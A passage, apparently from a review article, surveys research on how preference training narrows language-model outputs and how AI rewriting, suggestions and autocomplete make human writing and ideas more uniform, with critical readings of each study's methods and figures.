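If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same amount, and the odds between them stay as they were. So the formula alone does not explain why a model would settle on one of two equally good jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the missing piece is a human preference for familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and what is easy to read. Suppose, then, that raters reward an answer for its real quality, and also add α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model:

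reward(y) = quality(y) + α × log ref(y)

Putting this into the optimum gives another factor of exp(α × log ref(y)/β), which is just ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

p(y) is proportional to ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, training raises each answer's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results, just as lowering the temperature does. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. Two equally good answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% start at odds of 1.5 to 1. After training, the odds are 1.5 to the power 6.7, or about 15 to 1, so the probabilities are about 94% and 6%.

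### How strong is the taste for familiar text?

The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They tested whether people rated the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 (standard error 0.07) with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the base model, and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

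In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. This tendency is modest but consistent, and it doesn't come entirely from human taste, because GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets.

One problem with using these results to predict how real models behave is that equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If clear writing is also more predictable, then some of the apparent preference for familiar writing is a preference for clear writing, and the estimate of α is too high.

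The other problem is that the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the power would be 1 + 0.57/(100 × 0.1), or 1.057. The 60% and 40% would then become roughly 61% and 39%. The example with 94% and 6% therefore shows how the mechanism works, not how large its effect is.

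The evidence that assistants are extremely lopsided in their answers is better than the evidence for how they became so. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models trained to follow instructions gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when the prompts called for an even spread over several options. For some prompts, the odds favoring one option over another were more than a million to one. Such odds would be above 1,000 to 1 even at a temperature of 2, so a user cannot fix this by turning up the temperature. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by asking the model for several answers along with their probabilities.

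### Collapse without any bias in the ratings

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and show that a taste for familiar text is not even necessary. For any two answers A and B, the formula gives

odds after training = odds before × exp( (reward of A − reward of B) / β )

A small difference in reward therefore becomes an enormous difference in probability when β is small. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(100), a number with 44 digits. No reward model scores equally good answers so evenly that gaps of this size never occur. Jiang and colleagues' finding that reward models agree less well with people on answers of similar quality makes the problem worse. (At this β, the power for 100-token answers in Zhang and colleagues' formula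 is also back to 6.7.)

They argue that this kind of collapse is what the training goal specifies, not a result of bad training, so better optimisation would make it more complete. In practice, developers stop training long before the optimum, which is presumably why the Olmo Instruct model lost 23 points of variety in preference training rather than all it had left.

When correct answers get exactly equal rewards, as they often do when an automatic check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a rare correct answer should stay as rare relative to a common one as it was before training, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to produce 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with the usual method, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which had been more probable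 from the start.

This result is more extreme than the formula predicts, unless the starting odds were already very lopsided. One likely reason is that training uses a limited number of sampled answers. If the answer 1 happens to come up more often in a batch, training reinforces it more often, which makes it come up more often still.

To fix this, they change the reward so that every answer above a chosen quality threshold gets a bonus that cancels out any lower starting probability. In the example with 60% and 40%, at β = 0.1, the less common answer needs a bonus of 0.1 × log(1.5), or about 0.04, to become as likely as the other. With this change, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

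The benefit was smaller on real chat requests. A model trained with the new reward gave 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per question, depending on the version, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for standard training and 4.0 before any training. But when measured with embeddings, its answers were no more varied than those from standard training, and less varied than before training.

### Can the model still give the other answer?

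All of these measurements used prompts that left the choice open. A narrow default might not matter much if users could get a different answer by asking for one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether they can, and distinguished two kinds of loss. In default collapse, the model nearly always takes one side when the prompt doesn't specify one. In steerability loss, it fails to take the other side even when told to.

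The researchers used CDEval, a set of questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of each value, making twelve copies per model. They repeated the experiment with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They held back some of the questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

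Default collapse came early in the first pass through the fine-tuning data, when the models were already choosing the trained side on nearly all of the held-back questions. This is hardly surprising, since every training example favoured that side, but the preference also carried over to topics that were not in the training data.

The loss of steerability is more surprising. Before training, the models could argue for either side on request. As training went on, they increasingly chose the side they were trained to take, even when the prompt told them to take the other. With DPO and RLHF, the models lost more steerability when the penalty for differing from the original model was weaker.

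A model might fail in this way because it refuses to take the other side, or because it can no longer tell which answer belongs to that side. To find out, Dierking and colleagues described a value and asked the models which of the two actions expressed it. Performance on this recognition test fell at about the same rate as steerability, and refusal explained only a small part of the failures. The researchers then trained the worst-affected Llama models on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default.

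A recovery this fast suggests that the models still had the knowledge but had lost access to it. But the recognition prompts and the steering prompts had very similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from the models learning to handle that kind of prompt. Multiple-choice questions also make the damage look worse than it is, because some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words. With more training, this ability declined too.

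The training was also far more one-sided than anything a company would use for a general assistant, which is trained towards thousands of competing goals. The experiment shows that strong pressure towards one view can make the opposite view harder to reach, but not how much this has happened in the chatbots people use.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse. The developer sets how often each view should appear, such as half the time each, and training penalises departures from that target. In theory, the best solution changes only how often each view appears, and the choice of answers within each view stays the same as under ordinary preference training. A stronger penalty brings the model closer to the target. If ordinary training would produce a split of 94% to 6% and the target is an even split, a penalty that weights the two equally produces a split of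 about 80% to 20%.

In two small trials, a Llama model was rewarded for favouring one side of a cultural value and given a target for a different value. It moved towards the rewarded side on the first value and closer to the target on the second. Someone still has to choose the target, and most contested questions have no obvious right proportion.

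## Essays, news and abstracts rewritten by language models

The Olmo measurements cover text that models write, but people also use models to polish their own drafts. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested how much writers still differ after a model polishes their drafts. They ran three studies on seven collections containing more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026.

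### How rewriting changes the spread

The main measure is the variance of writing complexity. For each text, the researchers calculated five numbers: the chance that two words drawn from it are the same, the unpredictability of its vocabulary, the share of its words that are distinct, the number of words it uses only once, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They averaged the five into one complexity score per text. The variance is the average squared distance between these scores and their mean.

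A low variance means that the texts are about equally complex. They could still have different subjects and share hardly any words, because the variance measures spread in only one aspect of form.

In the rewriting experiment, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science preprints, all written before ChatGPT was released. They asked three models, now several generations old, either to rephrase each text or to rewrite it with the best grammar and syntax. The table shows how the variance changed.

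| Model and request | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B, grammar | +23% | −24% |

The paper's summary gives the fall in variance as 21% to 50%, which leaves out the two smallest falls and the one rise. Variance also makes the change look larger than it is, because it squares distances from the mean. A fall of 21% to 50% means the typical distance shrank by 11% to 29%.

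The effect also depends on the kind of text. The variance of speeches in the US Congress fell by 23% to 58%, but the same two requests left the variance almost unchanged when GPT-3.5 rewrote students' stream-of-consciousness essays.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting kept the meaning, since 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their originals. But Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity is a weak guide to meaning. Sourati's team did only a small human check, in which four of the researchers compared 20 stories with their rewritten versions and rated nearly all of them very similar. Rewriting loses voice more easily than meaning. In one story, a prisoner tied to a chair can still turn a little. GPT-3.5, asked to rewrite it in an academic style, wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

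### Before and after ChatGPT

To find out whether public writing has become more uniform, Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance in three collections: 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 preprint abstracts and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local US news sites. The analysis starts in January 2018 and runs to November 2024 for the stories and abstracts, and to November 2023 for the news articles.

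They fitted a line to each series and let its level and slope change when ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022.

| Texts | Trend before the launch | Jump at the launch | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstracts | Falling | None | Falling almost three times as fast |
| Reddit stories | Flat | None | Falling |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Large fall | Falling (barely significant) |

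A second method, the Granger test, measures whether one series improves predictions of another that already use the second series' past. In this test, the share of texts that the detector Binoculars classed as AI-written helped to predict the variance of the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not of the Patch articles.

These results show that variance fell faster, or began to fall, after late 2022. They are much weaker evidence that AI was the cause. There was no comparison group of writers without access to chatbots, so anything else that changed in those years, including who was posting, could have contributed. Abstracts were becoming more uniform long before ChatGPT, and the reasons may have persisted or grown stronger.

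The Patch result is particularly hard to attribute to AI. It is the only series with a sudden drop at the launch, when the chatbot was days or weeks old and few local reporters can have been using it. The detected share of AI text also had no predictive value in that series.

The Reddit test is less reliable than it looks. It used the previous 20 months to predict each month, so it had to estimate about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data. More than half of those months came before ChatGPT, when most of the stories the detector flagged were probably false alarms. Sourati and colleagues interpret the 20 months as a sign that Reddit users adopted AI slowly, but the test uses all 20 months together and does not identify a delay of that length. The shortage of data also weakens the negative result for Patch, where the test had even fewer months.

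The main evidence that AI made the complexity of texts less varied is that models usually reduce this variance when they rewrite a text, and that it fell as more people began to use them. To be confident that AI caused the fall, researchers would need to assign the tool at random, as the co-writing experiments do, or compare the same authors with and without it. Records of grant abstracts have the same limitation.

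### Guessing the author from the text

Psychologists use writing style to study personality and mental health, so a loss of variety could also remove information about the writer. In their second study, Sourati and colleagues used texts by people whose traits were known from questionnaires or public records. They trained classifiers to predict each trait from the original texts, then tested the same classifiers on rewritten versions.

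The scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows what share of their advantage over random guessing the classifiers lost.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
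| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The classifiers were not much better than chance to begin with, so the average loss of about six points was a large share of their advantage. They lost between a third and a half of it on most traits, and nearly all of it on age.

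Some of this loss may come from training the classifiers on unedited writing, rather than from a loss of information. A signal can survive rewriting in a form that the classifiers were not trained to detect. Training new classifiers on the rewritten texts would show how much of it remains.

The third study looked for the word habits behind the loss, and its results are less clear than the summaries suggest. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that models weakened. Rewriting lowered that correlation only slightly, from 0.064 to 0.055. The drop was enough to make it statistically insignificant, but even a correlation of 0.064 was of little use for judging anyone's personality. A better example is the tendency of women to use more negative-emotion words than men, which shrank by nearly two thirds.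 The much stronger link between such words and neuroticism did not weaken.

### Essays that stop taking sides

Language models can change a text's meaning as well as its style. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A randomly chosen 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without help.

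About half of those with access to the model had it write much of the essay. The share of these heavy users' essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than in the unaided group. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 unaided essays were neutral, for example, about 51 in every 100 essays by heavy users would be.

The experiment can't show that using the model made people give up their opinions. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the most willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 people in one randomly assigned group with all 45 in the other would avoid this problem.

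The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the unaided writers rated theirs, but were just as satisfied with them. The 28 lighter users, who asked the model for information or criticism or didn't use it at all, produced ratings and essays similar to those of the unaided group. This fits the idea that the harm comes from letting a model write the text, though here too the participants chose for themselves how to use the model.

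### The same drafts revised by people and by models

The second part of the study avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's changes to an essay with the student's own.

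They computed an embedding for every draft and revision and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, with an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were long and nearly parallel, and ended in a region that contained no human drafts or revisions.

Two-dimensional plots can mislead, as the metaphors about time showed, but this one is fairly trustworthy on the main point. It is a flat projection, like a shadow, and a projection can make distant points look close but cannot make close points look distant. If the models' essays are separate from the human ones in the plot, they are separate in the full set of numbers as well. (The plot of the essays about money used a different method, which can exaggerate clusters.)

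The models' changes in wording also went in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, while the students changed the frequency of most word types by less than 5%. The models also used more positive words, more negative words and more analytical language.

The claim that even light edits change an essay's meaning needs qualifying. Abdulhai and colleagues report large shifts from "minimal" edits, but they told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which is not a request for light editing. When asked only to correct the grammar, without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini shifted the essays about a fifth as far and Gemini about a ninth as far. Adding the comments to the grammar request made the shift about three times as large, as measured with another embedding model. Many of those comments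 were about content, so they conflicted with the request to correct only the grammar.

A small shift in a text's embedding can hide a serious change in its meaning. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America was not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so the argument no longer makes sense. Yet it would barely change the embedding, because the two versions have nearly the same subject and vocabulary. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to doubt that a similarity of 0.95 means that a text's meaning is intact.

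The changes also appear outside experiments. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detector judged to be written by a model. Criticism for a lack of clarity was more than twice as common in the human reviews, and praise for reproducibility was more than twice as common in the models' reviews. The models' reviews also had higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 in the paper's results, although its abstract gives the difference as a full point.

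### Why "average" is the wrong word

The arrows in the plot point the same way and stop outside the human essays, which suggests that models move essays in a shared direction rather than towards the average. If models made essays average, the arrows would point inwards from all sides and stop in the middle. The classifiers' mistakes support the same conclusion. The classifiers guessed that the people whose texts were rewritten were older, more often male, more often Democrats and less empathetic than they really were. If rewriting had only blurred the signs of who wrote a text, the wrong guesses should have been spread fairly evenly.

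The plot is good evidence of a shift but not of narrowing, because parallel arrows of equal length would leave the essays as varied as they were. The evidence of narrowing comes mostly from the variance of complexity. The shift and the narrowing seem to happen at once, since the average complexity of the texts rose while its variance fell in the three collections that Sourati and colleagues tracked over time.

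The neutral essays about money best fit the word "average", since neutrality is the midpoint between yes and no. The edited essays about self-driving cars tended to move towards support for the technology, so editing did not always move essays towards the middle.

### News articles with no loss of vocabulary

*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) found no loss of variety in the vocabulary of news articles. The study compared about 33,000 English-language articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024, from 20 countries. If AI were making vocabulary poorer, the later articles should contain more repetition.

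Two of the three measures of vocabulary hardly changed. The third, the average number of words in an article before the share of distinct words drops below 72%, rose from 214 to 255. Words that language models are known to favour, such as "delve", grew from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI has made the vocabulary of individual news articles poorer. It has little bearing on whether articles have become more alike, because all three measures are calculated within a single article. If every journalist used the same large set of words, each article would score well even as the news as a whole became more uniform. Something similar happened in an experiment reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), where AI help enriched Indian writers' vocabulary and so brought it closer to that of Americans.

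Fitterer and colleagues suspect that their measures are unsuited to detecting a loss of variety across a large collection. Their result is also compatible with the rise in average complexity in the other study. The rewriting experiments provide stronger counterevidence, because some combinations of model, request and text showed no narrowing.

### When models learn from the writers they influence

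All of these studies treat the model as fixed. Many critics expect variety to fall further with each generation of models, as new ones learn from text that old ones helped to write. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) analysed different arrangements mathematically in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* and found a less simple picture than these critics expect.

They describe a writer's style as a set of frequencies, such as how often the writer uses certain words or constructions. Every writer has a preferred style that never changes. At each step, the writer's actual style moves some of the way towards a target:

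target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

The number λ is the pressure to conform. At 0 the writer ignores the model, and at 1 the writer copies it.

In an invented example, one writer wants "I" to make up 8% of their words, another wants 2%, and a model uses it for 1%. If λ is 0.5 for both writers and the model never changes, each writer ends up halfway between their own preference and the model's rate, at 4.5% and 1.5%. The gap between them halves, and both use "I" less than they would like.

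If developers keep retraining the model on what the two writers produce, the model's style also shifts. It settles at 5%, the average of the writers' preferences, and the writers settle at 6.5% and 3.5%. The gap between them is still three points, so retraining removes the overall shift but does not change how much variety is lost.

In the third arrangement, each writer has a personal model that learns partly from that writer and partly from everyone. A number ρ gives the share that comes from the writer's own text. The gap between two writers is then their preferred gap multiplied by

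(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

| Arrangement | First writer | Second writer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 8% | 2% | 6 points |
| Shared model that never changes | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3 points |
| Shared model, retrained | 6.5% | 3.5% | 3 points |
| Personal models, ρ = 2/3 | 7.25% | 2.75% | 4.5 points |
| Personal models, ρ = 1 | 8% | 2% | 6 points |

The fixed and retrained models leave exactly the same variety only if all writers feel the same pressure to conform. When Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers who felt different amounts of pressure, retraining left somewhat less variety than a fixed model did. Personal models that learned only from their own user left three times as much variety as those that learned only from the whole group. These writers were also invented, so the figures are not forecasts.

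Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why people would conform. A writer who adopts the common style gains clarity and approval but sounds less like themselves. Conforming also harms others who want to stand out, because it leaves them one fewer distinctive writer to stand out from. Writers don't consider this harm when choosing a style, so they conform more than would be best for the group. If nobody cares about being distinctive, the harm disappears and the convergence is useful standardisation.

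The reassuring result about retraining assumes that a retrained model ends up with the average style of its users, and that writers' own preferences don't change. Preference training could push the model away from that average each time, and then the shift would return. If people come to prefer the style they have been reading and writing, the differences between writers shrink further with every round, and in the extreme case where everyone is drawn to the same style, the variety disappears completely. There is some sign that habits do change. Fitterer and colleagues cite work by Yakura and others, who found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in speech after its release.

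## Stories and ideas produced with a model's suggestions

A model can also influence a text by suggesting what it should be about before anyone starts writing. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested how this affects variety by asking 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults.

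The study had three randomly assigned groups of writers. One group had no help, one could ask GPT-4 for a single story idea, and one could ask for up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and writers could not copy and paste it. About 88% of the writers who could ask for an idea did so. Every idea on a given topic, such as the open seas, came from the same short prompt.

Another 600 people each read six stories, without knowing who had received help, and rated them on nine-point scales. Stories from the one-idea group scored 5.4% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness, which meant how suitable and publishable a story seemed. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% and 9.0% higher. The ideas mainly helped writers who had done poorly on the divergent association task, raising their stories to the level of those by the most creative writers, whose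 own ratings hardly changed.

### How much more alike the stories were

Doshi and Hauser measured each story's similarity to the others in its group as the cosine between its embedding and the average embedding of the others, multiplied by 100. Unaided stories scored 90.0 on average. Access to one idea from the model raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72.

The paper also gives these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, which are percentages of the range of scores among the unaided stories (8.10 points from lowest to highest). As a share of the score itself, the 0.87-point increase was about 1%. Neither kind of percentage is very informative, because the range depends on two extreme stories, and embedding scores for stories on related topics are high anyway. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, gives a better sense of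 the size of the effect. The published standard errors imply that it was about 1.6 points, so access to AI ideas made the stories more alike by roughly half a standard deviation.

The likely reason is that writers stayed close to the ideas they received. Their stories were about 5% more similar to those ideas than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off. A writer gets better ratings by using the model, but if every writer does so, readers get a narrower range of stories. Doshi and Hauser fear a downward spiral, in which good ratings encourage writers to rely on AI even more. The experiment did not test this, and the spiral would continue only if the ratings stayed high. Each reader saw only six stories, on three topics and from a mixture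 of groups. Someone who had read fifty AI-inspired sea adventures might not find the next one novel, and the ratings advantage from using the model would then shrink as more writers used it.

### The average effect across studies

Doshi, Hauser and co-authors later described the same pattern in other tasks, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling, in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). In the broadest summary of the evidence, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies of people working with and without generative AI. They found an average effect of d = 0.334, which they also report in a conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026).

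Here d is the difference between the two groups' average similarity scores divided by the standard deviation, where a work's score measures how much it resembles the rest of its group. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 0.334 means that 63% of AI-assisted works score higher than the average unaided work, and that a randomly chosen AI-assisted work scores higher than a randomly chosen unaided one 59% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. Nobody could notice this effect in a single story, but it could matter across millions of users. Because d has no fixed relation to the number of different ideas, a d of 0.334 does not mean that a third of the variety disappears.

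The effect remained when de Rooij and Biskjaer varied their analysis, and publication bias (journals' tendency to favour positive results) did not explain it. It was larger for tasks that limited what counted as a good idea. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) contrasts asking for ways to improve public transport, where the effect was strongest, with asking for creative uses of a paperclip. A practical problem probably has fewer obvious solutions, and a model tends to suggest the obvious ones first.

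A few of the studies compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and also found a small loss of variety. A much larger one, by a team including Johnson, Duckworth and Green, examined personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. After ChatGPT's release, the words became more varied while the ideas became more alike, both within and between essays. The team also ran three controlled experiments in which using AI had the same two effects, so the evidence that AI caused the change does not depend on timing alone. The Olmo models' stories changed in a similar way during training.

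An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss of diversity with AI assistance, with g = −0.863 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.33 to −0.40. Here g is d corrected for small samples, and negative values mean less diversity. The review covered 28 studies, but this estimate used only six results from four of them, and those results varied far more than chance would explain. Without one extreme result, the estimate fell to −0.656. Each result counted for about a sixth of the total, which implies that the extreme one was about −1.9.

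One of the four studies does not really belong in the estimate, because it compared stories written by people with stories written by 60 models. That comparison measures how much models repeat one another rather than what happens when people use them. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, since the estimate stayed negative whichever result Holzner and colleagues left out. The estimate from 19 studies is a better guide to the effect's size.

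### After people stop using the model

If people learn habits from a model, their ideas could stay similar after they stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 university students over seven days. Each day, the students listed creative uses for an object and proposed new features for a product. From the second day to the sixth, 31 of them used ChatGPT and the other 30 worked alone. All the students worked alone on the first and last days, and in a follow-up about a month later, when they listed uses for a sponge.

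ChatGPT users did better on both tasks while they had the tool, but most of that advantage was gone on the seventh day. Their answers stayed similar for longer. The average embedding similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other group on the first day, and 0.39 and 0.33 at the follow-up.

The gap is small and comes from one short task. About half of it comes from a drop in the control group's figure since the first day, and because the object was different each time, it is unclear which group really changed. The reported significance (p ≤ 0.001) may also be too strong, because each student's answers enter many of the pairs, so hundreds of comparisons contain much less information than hundreds of separate people would. The students could also have kept using ChatGPT in their own time, in which case the follow-up would not show what happens after people stop.

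In the larger meta-analysis, the few studies of lasting effects also found that people's ideas stayed more alike on later tasks. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary.

### Experiments in which variety rose or held steady

Seeing a model's ideas can also make people's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) recruited 844 volunteers, mostly through Reddit and a newsletter for creative professionals. The volunteers saw example uses for an object such as a tyre, ranked them by creativity and then proposed a use of their own. In the control condition, all six examples came from earlier participants, so ideas passed along chains of 20 responses. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from GPT-3.5, with or without an AI label.

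Participants who saw many AI ideas produced more varied ideas than the control group. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value in one group is higher than every value in the other, the difference was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. With only a few AI ideas, the difference was 0.11 without labels, and there was no significant increase with them. An automatic creativity score did not change in any condition.

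When people in the chains saw only one another's ideas, their own ideas grew more alike as the chain went on. Adding many AI ideas stopped this, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas interrupted the group's convergence on a few themes. But only the AI ideas came from outside the chain after it had started. New ideas from people outside the chain might have worked just as well, and no condition tested that.

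Holzner and colleagues used this experiment in their review to compare the creativity of people and models, but left it out of their diversity estimate. Including it would have made the estimated loss of diversity smaller.

In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were alike because the model's suggestions were alike. They ran one of the original prompts 30 times, and the resulting plots had an average similarity of 91.0 on the 100-point scale. They then had a model invent ten personas, including Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and asked GPT-4o to write 30 plots as each persona. Similarity averaged 87.4 between plots from the same persona and 82.9 between plots from different personas.

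Wan and Kalman then repeated the story experiment with ideas drawn at random from these 300 plots, and analysed 97 stories. On Doshi and Hauser's measure, similarity was 0.49 points lower with access to one plot and 0.36 points lower with access to five, but neither difference was significant. In pairwise comparisons, stories from the one-plot group were significantly more varied than unaided stories (p = 0.019). There was no significant difference between the groups in a more cautious test that gave each story a single score (p = 0.103). The evidence that personas increased variety is therefore weak.

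The evidence that the personas prevented a loss is better, despite the small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the one-plot result runs from about −1.4 to +0.5 points, which excludes the original increase of 0.87. However, no group in the new experiment received ideas from the original prompt, so the comparison is between two experiments that used different models and different people. The personas also may not be the only cause. GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots in a single list, so it could avoid repeating itself, much as in Zhang and colleagues' method, whereas the original prompt produced one plot at a time.

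### Why the results differ

An invented example shows how the same repetitive model could raise variety in one setting and lower it in another. Suppose that two people working alone have the same idea 10% of the time, that two of the model's suggestions match 40% of the time, and that the model's ideas never match people's own. If a share s of people adopt a suggestion, the chance that two people end up with the same idea is

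(1 − s)² × 0.1 + s² × 0.4

| Share who adopt a suggestion | Two people match | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 8% | 12.5 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8 |
| 80% | 26% | 3.8 |

When few people adopt suggestions, the model adds ideas that the group would not have had, but its repetition outweighs that benefit when most people adopt them. If the suggestions were more varied and matched each other only 10% of the time, the effective number would be about 15 even with 80% of people adopting them.

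The experiments fit this pattern fairly well. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, most writers who could ask for AI ideas did so, and the ideas for each topic came from a single prompt. Wan and Kalman made the suggestions more varied and found no loss of variety. Ashkinaze and colleagues mixed AI ideas with human ones and left people free to ignore them.

The control groups also differed. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers didn't see anyone else's ideas, so nothing in the experiment made their stories more alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group saw other people's ideas and converged on them, which made it easier for AI to add variety. A model may therefore make ideas more alike among people who would otherwise think alone, and more varied in a group whose members already copy one another.

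Similarity also depends on how much of the work people hand over to the model. In an experiment by Chen and Chan, cited by Wan and Kalman, the similarity between advertisements rose by 60% when a model wrote them for people, and by 32% when it reviewed what people had written. The experiment is also one of the four studies behind Holzner and colleagues' large estimate.

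## Indian and American writers using the same writing assistant

When people accept a model's suggestions, their writing becomes more like what the model writes by default, when nobody specifies a culture or style. Sourati and colleagues argue in the preprint of their review that this default reflects the norms of English-speaking and wealthier populations rather than a world average.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) scores the cultural distance between models and countries, with lower scores for closer matches. When the prompt named no country, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 87 for the United States, 187 for India and 255 for Japan. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 52 for the United States and 258 for China, so a model's default culture doesn't simply follow its developer's nationality.

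### The autocomplete experiment

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online, all of whom had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words. Three were about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday. The researchers chose the fourth, an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, to bring out underlying values rather than visible customs.

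Some participants, chosen at random, received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions were up to ten words long and appeared in grey after the writer's text, and writers pressed Tab to accept them. The model's instructions did not mention the writer's country. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although it could switch to Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context.

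| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI / with AI | 24 / 36 | 29 / 29 |
| Suggestions accepted, average per task | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
| Time per task without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per task with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

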